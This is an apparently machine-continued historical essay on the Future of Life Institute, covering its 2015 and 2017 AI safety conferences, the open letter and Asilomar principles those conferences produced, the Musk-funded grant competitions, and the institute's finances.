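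The founders do not seem to have changed their minds about the other risks. The group had made AI safety its first major goal in March, and a small team of volunteers could not organise an international conference and do much else. After the conference, FLI returned to other subjects. A review of FLI's year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), describes a large brainstorming meeting on biotechnology in April 2015 with George Church and other experts. FLI then endorsed a statement by the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists concerned about the creation of dangerous pathogens. In October it relaunched its website to cover biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change as well as AI.

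There were also exceptions to FLI's practice of leaving research to others. Aguirre started Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, partly because he thought FLI would need to know what was likely to happen. Conn calls it "something of an offshoot of FLI". It became a leading forecasting site, but Aguirre told Filan that it had been "surprisingly little" use to FLI. He found that decisions rarely depended on whether an event was 70 or 80 per cent likely, and that the real value came from working out exactly what question to ask.

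The clearest exception was a map of AI safety research produced by Richard Mallah. Mallah worked in machine learning and had joined FLI in 2014, according to a conference profile, SCAI's *Richard MALLAH*. He made the map with advice from safety researchers while FLI was preparing for its second big conference, held in January 2017. The map arranges hundreds of technical topics in a hierarchy, with two levels of explanation for each, notes on how they connect, and nearly 500 references, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report*. Mallah used the same material for a survey paper and an interactive chart.

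The chart, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Research Landscape*, combines several existing research agendas with other papers on AI and machine learning. Mallah was organising other people's results more than adding new ones, a kind of research that suits a convener. A newcomer could use the chart to find a problem close to their own field, and FLI could use it to see which subjects a meeting should cover. In 2021 Mallah was executive director of the Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety, which had recruited him because of the chart, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Richard Mallah*.

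## The conferences of 2015 and 2017 and the documents they produced

FLI's main method as a convener was to invite people to a private meeting, ask them to help with a text that nearly all of them could accept, and then publish it for others to sign. Researchers who had not attended could see from the signatures how many of their colleagues thought the subject worth attention.

FLI held its first conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, producing a research agenda and an open letter supporting it. Two years later it held a larger conference at Asilomar in California, which produced a list of 23 principles.

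### The guests and the rules in Puerto Rico

Seventy-nine people attended "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, according to FLI's first annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015). FLI's conference page, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists a scientific organising committee of eleven, with Tegmark as the only FLI founder. Nine members worked in AI, including all three founders of DeepMind, as well as Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Two others, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, had chaired the AAAI panel that in 2009 expressed doubt about an intelligence explosion. These researchers gave the meeting the standing in AI that FLI's physicists lacked.

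FLI wanted the people building AI to meet experts in economics, law and ethics, and to agree with them on promising research directions. The guests included Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, and Google's general counsel, Kent Walker. At least twelve people in the group photograph had founded or worked for MIRI, FHI or CSER. That was a lot for three such small organisations, but the newcomers still far outnumbered them.

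The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talk or statements without permission. They also applied the Chatham House rule, under which guests may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on Less Wrong, FLI did not make the conference public until it was over. These precautions made attending easier, because professors could come and disagree with everything without having to explain their attendance to reporters. They also mean that most of what outsiders know about the discussion comes from the organisers, who had reason to call it a success.

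### A balanced agenda

The conference had four themes, and the first morning gave each of them one review talk. A three-hour session on each theme followed, usually with a few 20-minute talks and then a panel. The order was as follows:

| Session | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday afternoon | The economic impact of AI | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne |
| Sunday morning | Whether, when and how people will create human-level AI | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell |
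| Sunday afternoon | "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk |
| Monday morning | Law and ethics for autonomous systems | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff Perkins, David Vladeck |

Jobs and self-driving cars therefore took up as much time as human-level AI and its consequences, and the most speculative subject came after a day and a half of more familiar ones. The title of that session allowed "fiction" as an answer, and one of the four speakers was Selman, whose own panel had been sceptical.

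The organisers also separated two questions that people tend to argue about together. On Sunday morning the speakers were to discuss only whether and when human-level AI would arrive. The organisers left the questions of what would happen then and whether machines would have goals for the afternoon.

Each of the first two days also had more than two hours for small-group discussions or free time on the beach.

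### The research priorities document

The conference's main product was a list of research questions. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided them into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term half starts with economics, law and ethics, for example how to forecast which jobs machines will take over and who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. It then turns to computer science, under four headings that return in the long-term half:

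| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Proving that a self-driving car's software meets its specification | Proving anything about a system that repeatedly modifies itself |
| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | Choosing a requirement that has no unwanted side effects | Getting a system to learn human values that nobody can write down in full |
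| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Detecting intrusions and malicious software | Building "containers" for systems that might behave badly |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | Passing control between an automated car and its driver | Designing systems that do not resist being switched off |

The difference between the first two headings matters most for AI safety. A proof that a system is correct shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. Even if the proof is flawless, the system can still do harm because the assumptions are false in the real world or the requirements were wrong. Russell and his co-authors give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the designer should have asked for a clean floor. If the robot can also empty its container,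 it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up.

This is the same problem as in Bostrom's example of the calculating machine, on a small and harmless scale. Presented this way, it looks like an ordinary software engineering problem that gets worse as systems become more capable. The second half presents topics that MIRI had been working on almost alone, such as self-modifying systems, as extensions of problems computer scientists already recognised.

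For the long-term half, Russell and his co-authors needed an argument that sceptics could accept. They argued only that the probability of human-level AI was "non-negligible", and that few researchers would confidently deny this. Eminent scientists had been wrong in such denials before. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They argued that even a small chance justified a modest investment, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

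The argument is good but limited. The historical examples are one-sided, since AI researchers had also repeatedly promised machines that did not arrive, but poor predictions in both directions still support uncertainty. The insurance comparison is weaker. Insurance pays out if the house burns down, whereas research done decades before anyone knows how advanced AI will work might turn out to be useless, so a sceptic could accept the probability and still prefer to wait.

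The document was most careful about the intelligence explosion, on which it mostly quoted other people, including the AAAI panel. It also rejected critics' description of its agenda as "anti-AI", stating that making the impact of AI beneficial was part of an AI researcher's duty.

Much of the document must have existed before the conference, although Conn wrote that it "emerged as the key product of the conference". FLI volunteers János Kramár and Richard Mallah had a large part in the first version, and the Future of Humanity Institute credits one of its researchers, presumably Dewey, as the conference's "technical agenda author". Guests were signing a letter in support of the document before they left, which required a draft. Eighteen people are thanked by name for their comments, including Hassabis of DeepMind and Muehlhauser of MIRI. The conference probably contributed revisions and,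 above all, endorsements.

### The open letter of January 2015

FLI published the letter on 11 January, six days after the conference ended (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). The four-paragraph text, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), begins with the recent successes of AI and what it might do for humanity, including ending disease and poverty. The signatories argue that because the potential is so great, it is worth studying how to gain the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommend more research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and state that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

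Nobody in the field could easily disagree with that sentence. For an engineer at a car company it could mean fewer software faults, and for Yudkowsky it could mean preventing human extinction. The letter's four paragraphs do not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "superintelligence", or any prediction of when, or whether, machines will match people. The letter refers readers to the research priorities document for examples, so anyone who signed was supporting a kind of research without having to accept the most alarming reason for it.

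In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's executive director, connected the near and distant concerns. He accepted that human-level AI was at least decades away, and possibly centuries, but thought people would need that time. To be "remotely ready", he argued, they should begin with the existing problems of understanding and controlling AI.

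Conn reported that "essentially everyone" at the conference had signed by the end. The first public count roughly supports this. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) gives over 70 signatories on 11 January, although a few, such as Hawking, are not in the conference photograph. The list soon extended well beyond the guests. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three researchers most closely associated with deep learning, also signed, and none is in the photograph.

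When the AAAI's magazine reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor counted nearly 7,000 signatures, many of them from AAAI fellows. FLI counted over 8,600 by the end of 2015, and the total is now 11,251. These totals include people who are not AI researchers, such as investors and at least one journalist. The names near the top of the list are better evidence of support within the profession, since they include the president of the AAAI, several of its past presidents and the heads of research groups at large companies.

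Open Philanthropy later wrote that FLI had organised the conference quickly, with an impressive group of participants and "a decisive result". Open Philanthropy was by then a partner, co-funding FLI's grants, and it let FLI's staff review its account before publication, but the account also criticises FLI's communication and planning in some detail. At the end of the conference, Musk pledged $10 million for the kind of research the letter recommended.

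### A larger and more mixed company at Asilomar

FLI called its second conference Beneficial AI 2017. About 160 people came, twice as many as in Puerto Rico, and Future of Life Institute's *Making a Difference* (2016) says preparing the event and its principles took many months. The programme in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) opens with a two-day workshop for researchers who had received FLI grants. FLI had no grantees two years earlier. The main conference followed, from the evening of 5 January to midday on the 8th.

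Bengio and LeCun now came in person, as did Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The heads of the American Civil Liberties Union and an American intelligence research agency also attended, along with a Human Rights Watch campaigner and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. So did Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who studied the harm AI was already doing to people. Other guests included the blogger behind Slate Star Codex, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and a United Nations chemical weapons inspector.

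Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) is the most useful account by someone who did not help to organise the meeting. It reports that most guests were American or European, and that when they discussed how to prevent an international race to build AI, they realised they had few contacts among Chinese or Russian researchers.

The 2017 agenda kept the structure of 2015, with economics first, law last, and human-level AI and superintelligence between them. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex thought this gave people an excuse to attend, since they could tell their friends that they were going to hear about unemployment and had only happened to be there when Musk talked about superintelligence. In one of the best-received talks, on "breaking the taboo" on AI safety, the speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who had studied the subject in secret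 from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too.

That story shows why a meeting can achieve something that private conversations cannot. Both men already thought the subject was worth studying, but neither knew that the other did. When respected people applaud a call to break the taboo, everyone in the room knows that everyone else has seen it too. Slate Star Codex called the result "common knowledge" that the research was valuable, but added drily that the conference could create this common knowledge whether or not people really agreed.

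FLI again protected the guests' privacy, this time with what it called a "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement). Speakers had to approve the release of their talks. Most did, and FLI put many of the sessions on YouTube within weeks, whereas in 2015 it had published only slides.

### How the principles came about

At Asilomar the guests had much more say over the text. FLI wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision, "should it exist". Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure:

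1. The organisers read existing reports on AI and made a long list of opinions about how people should manage it.
2. They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of draft principles.
3. Before the conference they surveyed the guests, who suggested changes and additions, and then revised the draft heavily.
4. Small groups at the conference discussed the principles. They proposed new ones, improved others and sometimes produced several competing versions of the same one.
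5. A final survey asked all the guests how far they supported each version of each principle.

FLI kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported. Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that, according to friends at other tables, some people rolled their eyes during the fourth step, others became very emotional, and a few tables "did everything short of come to blows".

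The threshold applied to each principle separately, so support for the whole list may have been well below 90 per cent. If a different tenth of the guests had rejected each of ten principles, everyone at the conference would have objected to something on the final list. The procedure was also designed to filter out disagreement. A proposal that a fifth of the guests opposed could not make the list, however important it was, unless someone reworded it until most of its opponents stopped objecting.

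The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides its list into three groups. Five principles concern research, including one on cooperation between teams to avoid cutting corners on safety. Thirteen concern ethics and values, from privacy to an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five concern longer-term issues and state openly what the 2015 letter had left out. They include planning for "catastrophic or existential risks", strict controls on AI that can improve itself, and developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. The clearest difference between the two texts is that 90 per cent of such a mixed group accepted these statements.

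Even here the drafters looked for neutral ground. In the "Capability Caution" principle, they cited the lack of consensus and said only that people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed with this one as a scientist, but it bothered him. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger and so distracted from job losses and terrorism.

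### The two conferences compared

| | Puerto Rico, 2015 | Asilomar, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 79 | About 160 |
| Known spending | About $145,000 on conferences in 2015, mainly this one | About $156,000 on conferences in 2016, mainly preparing this one |
| Text | A four-paragraph letter and a research agenda | 23 principles |
| How guests approved it | By signing the letter | By a vote on each principle |
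| First signatures | Over 70 by 11 January 2015 | Over 1,500 by 31 January 2017 |
| Signatures now | 11,251 | 5,720 |

The spending figures are calculated from percentages in FLI's annual reports, 5 per cent of $2.9 million in 2015 and 6 per cent of $2.6 million in 2016. The 2016 figure excludes FLI's spending in 2017, when the Asilomar conference took place, so Asilomar cost more than the table shows. Tallinn was the only sponsor of the Puerto Rico conference, while Asilomar had five sponsors. Both sums were small compared with the research funding that followed the Puerto Rico conference.

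*CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives the early count of signatures for the principles. A later tally listed 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people, so about a third of the signatories came from the field. The 2017 conference was bigger and more famous than the 2015 one, but its principles drew fewer signatures than the 2015 letter. Publicity may explain part of the difference, since the letter was more newsworthy. The principles also contain 23 statements, any of which could make a careful reader hesitate to sign.

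### Whether the texts committed anyone to anything

Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher in Wisconsin, had attended the Puerto Rico conference, commented on the research priorities document and signed the 2015 letter. FLI did not invite him to the Asilomar conference, and he refused to sign the principles it produced. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard 2017), he wrote that the principles were well intended but contained "much ambiguity". Under two of them, AI should conform to human values, but people's values conflict. Under two more, the benefits of AI should be shared, which could mean bare subsistence for those who lose their jobs and vast wealth for the owners of AI. He argued that unless companies had to reveal what their systems were for and how they worked, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principles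 fairly.

Slate Star Codex, who enjoyed the conference, was blunter and called most of the principles "generic platitudes".

The 2017 conference was held at Asilomar, where some 140 scientists had met in 1975 to discuss new techniques for combining DNA from different organisms. According to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, those scientists agreed to voluntary restrictions on their own research and drafted guidance on how to do the experiments safely. The 2017 principles look weaker by comparison, since they did not require anyone who signed them to stop or change any particular piece of work. The comparison is a little unfair, because the biologists were dealing with experiments they already knew how to do, whereas the AI researchers had no agreed method for making an advanced system safe and so could not have required one.

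FLI replied that it had never meant the principles as rules. In its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped that the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". FLI then published interviews with researchers about individual principles, including Weld's complaint. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, also defended the principles. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* quotes him as saying that the group had been trying to set standards "in a field that has no cohesive identity", which made the task much harder.

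This answer works better for the 2015 letter than for the principles. Vague wording did the letter little harm, because it only had to make a kind of research respectable, and the accompanying document contained specific problems that researchers could start on immediately. The principles concern how companies and governments should behave, and the difficulty arises when safety conflicts with profit or with winning a race. A company could sign the principle against cutting corners and remain the only judge of its own compliance.

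California's legislature unanimously endorsed the Asilomar principles in August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute calls the measure legislation, but it was a resolution, which expressed the legislature's support and placed no duties on AI developers. This use of the principles was consistent with the organisers' modest description of them.

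## Passing donors' money on to outside researchers

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million to fund the research that its open letter recommended. FLI announced the gift on the 15th, four days after publishing the letter, and presented it as a response. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," Musk said in the announcement, which Siegel (2015) republished in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. He had been considering such a programme since the previous summer, so the letter probably didn't first persuade him, but it showed that AI researchers would welcome the money.

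FLI's new task was regranting, or collecting money from donors and awarding it to outside projects. Under the gift's terms, FLI could spend at most $6 million of it on the first round of grants, in equal payments of $2 million a year for three years. FLI held the other $4 million for later. The terms appear in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the published reasoning of Open Philanthropy, which co-funded the round and shared staff with the charity evaluator GiveWell.

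### The request for proposals

Within weeks FLI issued a request for proposals, a public call for researchers to apply for grants on stated subjects. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) set two tests. A project had to be "topical", meaning that it aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial and not just more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI came to far exceed its current abilities, including work on present-day problems that might be a first step. A project also had to be "impactful", judged by the good it was expected to do per dollar. A project that was unlikely to succeed could qualify if success would be important enough. FLI referred applicants to the research priorities document for examples of suitable questions.

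FLI wanted to pay for research that other funders would turn down. It told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of computer science, and vice versa. FLI's answers to applicants' questions, in *An International Request for Proposals*, warned against "fishing for money", or recasting an existing research programme to fit the call. FLI promised not to fund such proposals, and not to renew any it funded by mistake.

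This rule was hard to apply. FLI hoped to attract AI researchers who had never worked on safety, but the easiest projects for them to propose were extensions of their existing work. Reviewers had to guess from a few pages whether a project changed direction.

The competition took less than six months from pledge to awards:

| Date in 2015 | Step | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| January | Subjects, criteria, grant sizes and a 15 per cent limit on universities' overhead charges | FLI, within the limits on Musk's money |
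| 1 March | Deadline for first proposals, mostly 300 to 500 words with a draft budget | A panel assembled by FLI chose which applicants to invite further |
| 17 May | Deadline for full proposals of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a research centre | Outside experts, chosen by FLI, reviewed them in confidence |
| Late June | Final meeting | The panel ranked the proposals and adjusted budgets |
| 1 July | Announcement of the winners | FLI, which then advised a donor-advised fund to pay them |
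| From September | First yearly payments | A review committee would decide on each renewal |

FLI therefore set the terms of the competition and chose outside reviewers, who picked the winners. Professors were familiar with this arrangement because American government science agencies used a similar one. FLI did not name the reviewers but described them as mostly professors of AI, law and economics, with some experts from industry.

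FLI's rough plan was to spend about 15 per cent of the money on education, but the grants the judges chose for conferences and education came to $448,807, less than 7 per cent of the total.

### One applicant in eight

According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report*, about 300 researchers requested a total of $105 million, and FLI had 16 reviewers. Even if only one person read each initial proposal, each reviewer would have had about 19 to read on average. FLI funded 37 teams, roughly one in eight applicants, and gave them about 7 per cent of the money requested.

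The second figure is lower because the winners' grants were small. The average request was about $350,000 and the average award about $181,000. Without the one large grant for a research centre, the average award was about $145,000. These grants were usually spread over two or three years.

FLI has published several totals for the round. The award announcement, which Kumar (2015) posted as *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, gives about $7 million. The annual report's headline figure is $7.1 million, but the 37 amounts it lists add up to $6,704,830. A later summary page, FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The $11 million in the headline of FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* is evidently the whole of Musk's pledge plus Open Philanthropy's contribution.

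None of these sources explains the differences. The $7.1 million is probably the amount available, since Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 add up to $7,186,000. The panel may have been unable to allocate all of it, because the rule of equal yearly payments made short projects awkward to fund. The $6.5 million might be what FLI eventually paid after the yearly renewals, when the committee could reduce or end a grant, but this is a guess. The itemised total is the safest figure for what FLI recommended in 2015.

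### Who received the money

Sorted by recipient, the 37 grants divide as follows:

| Recipients | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and academic institutes | 28 | $4,366,293 | 65% |
| Nick Bostrom's research centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Nonprofits and projects in FLI's circle | 6 | $718,787 | 11% |
| Researchers funded through Theiss Research, a nonprofit | 2 | $119,750 | 2% |

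The university grants covered a wide range of subjects. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the AAAI, received $200,000 to study how a system can behave cautiously in situations its designers never anticipated. Manuela Veloso, a past president of the AAAI, received the same amount for work on robots that explain their decisions. Heather Roff studied human control of autonomous weapons, and Michael Webb of Stanford studied how to manage AI's economic effects. Stuart Russell's grant of $342,727 was the largest for a single project.

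Bostrom's grant paid for a joint centre of FHI in Oxford and CSER in Cambridge to work on AI strategy and policy. The grant was at the top of the range FLI had set for a centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said the money would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI.

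The largest of the six grants to organisations and projects in FLI's circle was $250,000 for MIRI to continue its mathematical work. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford, received $119,670 to model which kinds of safety research to fund first. CFAR received $111,757 to teach reasoning skills to AI researchers. Its summer programme received another $88,050, which FLI listed under Stanford, where the applicant worked. Seth Baum, co-founder of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, received $100,000 to model how people might come to build a superintelligence.

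The sixth grant went to AI Impacts, a project on forecasting AI that FLI listed under MIRI. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the $49,310 from FLI, with $8,700 from FHI, would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority in March 2015 and saw FLI's competition as the first to offer mainstream academics money for this research. Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's programme officer, read the first proposals with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that FLI would have to reject a number of promising projects if it had only $6 million. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI that it planned to give at least $1 million. After the panel's final meeting, it decided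 to give enough for FLI to fund every proposal the panel had placed among the strongest.

Open Philanthropy's money also made it easier to work within the yearly limit on Musk's money. For example, if the panel had approved $2 million of work for the first year, with a quarter of it for one-year projects, $500,000 of Musk's money would have had no project to fund in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy could cover short projects, and Lempel persuaded many other applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

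Another reason was Open Philanthropy's worry that good researchers who applied and were turned down might lose interest in AI safety altogether.

FLI shared all the proposals and the panel's written reports with Open Philanthropy, whose representatives attended the final meeting. Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy, also sat on the review panel. Open Philanthropy, which assessed the grants after a year and a half, reported that he argued for 11 initial proposals that would probably not have advanced without him. Ten of them advanced and four won grants. The judges were therefore less separate from the donors than FLI's published procedure suggests, though Amodei was an AI expert and most of the 11 proposals he supported did not win grants.

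GiveWell also had several reservations. As a partner, FLI had reason to be frank about weak proposals, but it was also a fundraiser and so had reason to praise them. After the first stage, FLI polled its reviewers and passed on an estimate of how many proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy then read the proposals and found "significantly fewer very strong" ones than the estimate had implied. It thought the schedule was too tight, and that FLI should have asked more people in AI to check the rules and the messages to applicants. It also considered an all-volunteer institute somewhat risky, although cheap.

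The most damaging problem may have been the size of the grants. The call had offered roughly $100,000 to $500,000 per project, but FLI later advised finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Ten of the 32 project grants fell below $100,000, three of them by less than $2,000. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing because a 15-page proposal seemed too much work for so little money. Those applicants stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two stages. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why the winners included little work on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks.

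Despite its criticisms, Open Philanthropy called the panel strong and was happy with its decisions. It blamed itself for a misunderstanding over the public announcement.

### Grants within the founders' network

FHI and CSER, which both already had close ties to FLI, shared the largest grant. That grant and the six smaller ones, together a third of the money, went to organisations or projects in the founders' existing network. Siegel noted that Russell and Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at the University of Padua, were on FLI's scientific advisory board. Including their grants brings the share to 42 per cent.

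Some of the ties were direct. Daniel Dewey of FHI helped run the competition in which his own institute's director won $1.5 million. Tallinn had co-founded both CSER and FLI and was a donor to MIRI, and most of FLI's founders were CFAR alumni. CSER (2015) described Musk as one of its advisers when it welcomed his gift. Word of the competition also spread through the same network. *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, a notice to the effective altruism community, encouraged readers to apply.

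FLI had several safeguards. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel ranked them. FLI would invite only one full proposal from each lead researcher or closely associated group. It published each winner's name, grant amount and project summary, and required yearly progress reports. Neither the call for proposals nor the answers to applicants' questions specifies when a reviewer or FLI member had to stand aside, although FLI may have had such a rule.

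The best testimony in FLI's favour comes from Open Philanthropy, which read the proposals and watched the panel work. It judged that the recommendations were based on quality, "without unduly prioritizing" either mainstream academics or the existing safety field. But its staff belonged to much the same network, as GiveWell disclosed at length. Nick Beckstead, who helped make its decisions on the grant, was a friend and former colleague of Dewey and a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI, now worked for GiveWell, and his successor at MIRI shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

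Some overlap was unavoidable, since the few existing organisations had much of the available expertise. No evidence has emerged that FLI overruled its reviewers to help a friend, but outsiders cannot rule out a subtler preference because the reviewers were anonymous and the rejected proposals are confidential. The centre grant is the hardest to defend on procedure alone, since it was by far the largest award and went to an institute that employed one of the organisers.

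### What the grantees produced

The Future of Life Institute counted 43 "published, peer-reviewed papers" from the grants by the end of 2016, along with 15 workshops and five university courses. The count is a little generous, since the list includes a working paper and an institute's technical report. Four of the papers give an idea of the research:

- Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats a person and a robot as partners in a game. Both score by how well the person's wishes are met, but only the person knows what those wishes are, so the robot has to learn them as the two interact.
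- Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind studied "safely interruptible" agents, systems that learn by trial and error and that an operator sometimes has to stop. They showed how to keep the interruptions from affecting what a system learns, so that it does not learn to avoid them.
- Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI devised logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The probabilities become more reliable as the method runs for longer, which could help in studying how a system might reason about its own future calculations.
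- Owain Evans of Oxford and two co-authors worked on inferring what people want from what they do. Their method allows for ignorance and inconsistency, so that a machine need not conclude that someone who procrastinates prefers the result.

The first three came from Russell's group, FHI and MIRI, which were all working on the subject before FLI had any money to give. MIRI was especially productive, with at least six of the listed papers from a grant of less than 4 per cent of the total. This weakens the case against funding the existing network, but it also makes it harder to credit FLI with the results, because MIRI would probably have done much of this work anyway.

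Open Philanthropy tried to estimate what the grants had added. It thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others, in its view, would probably not have happened without FLI's competition and were promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It thought eight grants within the effective altruism community had paid for work that was somewhat likely to happen anyway. It said it would probably not have funded the six projects on policy and strategy. About eight of the 37 projects had depended on Open Philanthropy's own money, and after their first year six of these had gone fairly well.

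The assessment is candid but tentative. Open Philanthropy had not studied the projects in depth, and many of the judgements came from Dewey, who had helped run the competition before moving there from FHI.

Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about the relabelling that FLI had tried to prevent. Some of the listed papers show how hard it is to recognise. For example, Stefano Ermon's group at Stanford published work on using hash functions, a standard tool of computer science, for probabilistic reasoning with guaranteed accuracy. Such guarantees are useful for safety, but a researcher with no interest in safety could have written much the same paper.

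FLI issued what it called multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which also made it harder for researchers to plan and to get their universities' approval to hire staff. Many three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost.

Those sums could fund a side project or part of a salary, but not a laboratory. They may have mattered more because they gave established researchers a respectable reason to spend time on the subject. Open Philanthropy believed that the competition had prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to think about safety, but was unsure how much. It also reported that, at Russell's urging, the NSF had used language similar to FLI's in one of its own calls for proposals. The NSF official had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, so the grants may have had little influence on the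 NSF's wording.

### The rest of Musk's pledge

In July 2015 FLI planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas proved most promising. It did not open a second competition until December 2017. By then other funders and research groups had entered the field, and FLI's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) argued that many of them were focusing on fairly immediate problems. FLI restricted the new round to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could outperform people at every cognitive task.

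This round was smaller and more selective than the previous one. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records 181 applications for $47 million. Ten teams, about one in eighteen, won grants and received 4 per cent of the money requested. The listed grants total $2,000,036, which matches the headline figure, unlike in the previous round. Ermon and Evans won grants in both rounds. Allan Dafoe's programme on the governance of AI received $276,000.

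Conn (2018) described both rounds as part of the original $10 million when announcing the awards in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*. At most $6 million of Musk's money went to the first round and $2 million to the second, so at least $2 million of the pledge remained. FLI did not account for the rest in the announcement or in its annual report for 2018.

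## Who paid for the institute and who did its work

Most of the money FLI reported spending from 2015 to 2017 went to researchers outside the institute. Running the institute cost far less, roughly $320,000 in 2015 and $420,000 in 2016. A handful of donors supplied most of this operating money, and until late 2015 nearly everyone who did the institute's work was unpaid.

### The tax returns

Larger American charities report their finances each year on a public tax return called Form 990. ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, a database of these returns, gives FLI's main figures from its first year onward. The bottom row of this table adds the spending FLI stated in its own annual reports, which began in 2015.

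| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $201,329 | $2,107,287 | $3,291,262 | $2,305,931 |
| Expenses | $22,410 | $1,704,686 | $2,713,185 | $1,952,106 |
| Net assets at year end | $178,919 | $581,519 | $1,159,596 | $1,513,421 |
| Officers' pay and salaries | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Spending in FLI's annual report | – | $2.9 million | $2.6 million | $2 million |

FLI spent about a ninth of what it received in 2014, which left it with $178,919 when the Puerto Rico conference opened on January 2, 2015. Its revenue exceeded its expenses in every year from 2014 to 2017.

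The two sets of spending figures agree for 2017, allowing for rounding. The return's figure for 2016 is about $113,000 higher than the annual report's. Its figure for 2015 is about $1.2 million lower, which rounding can't explain.

### The donor-advised fund

The most likely explanation is that the grants came from a donor-advised fund, an account from which a public charity makes grants on the advice of the donor or the donor's delegate. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) thanked the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large Californian charity, for managing the fund behind its grants, and FLI's list of the 37 awards gives the amounts it had "recommended". If the foundation paid a university directly from the fund, FLI could fairly count the grant among its achievements even though the money never passed through its own accounts.

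The returns support part of this explanation. Musk pledged $10 million in January 2015, but FLI received only $7.9 million from all donors over the four years. It ended 2015 with less than $600,000, so most of the pledge was evidently held outside FLI.

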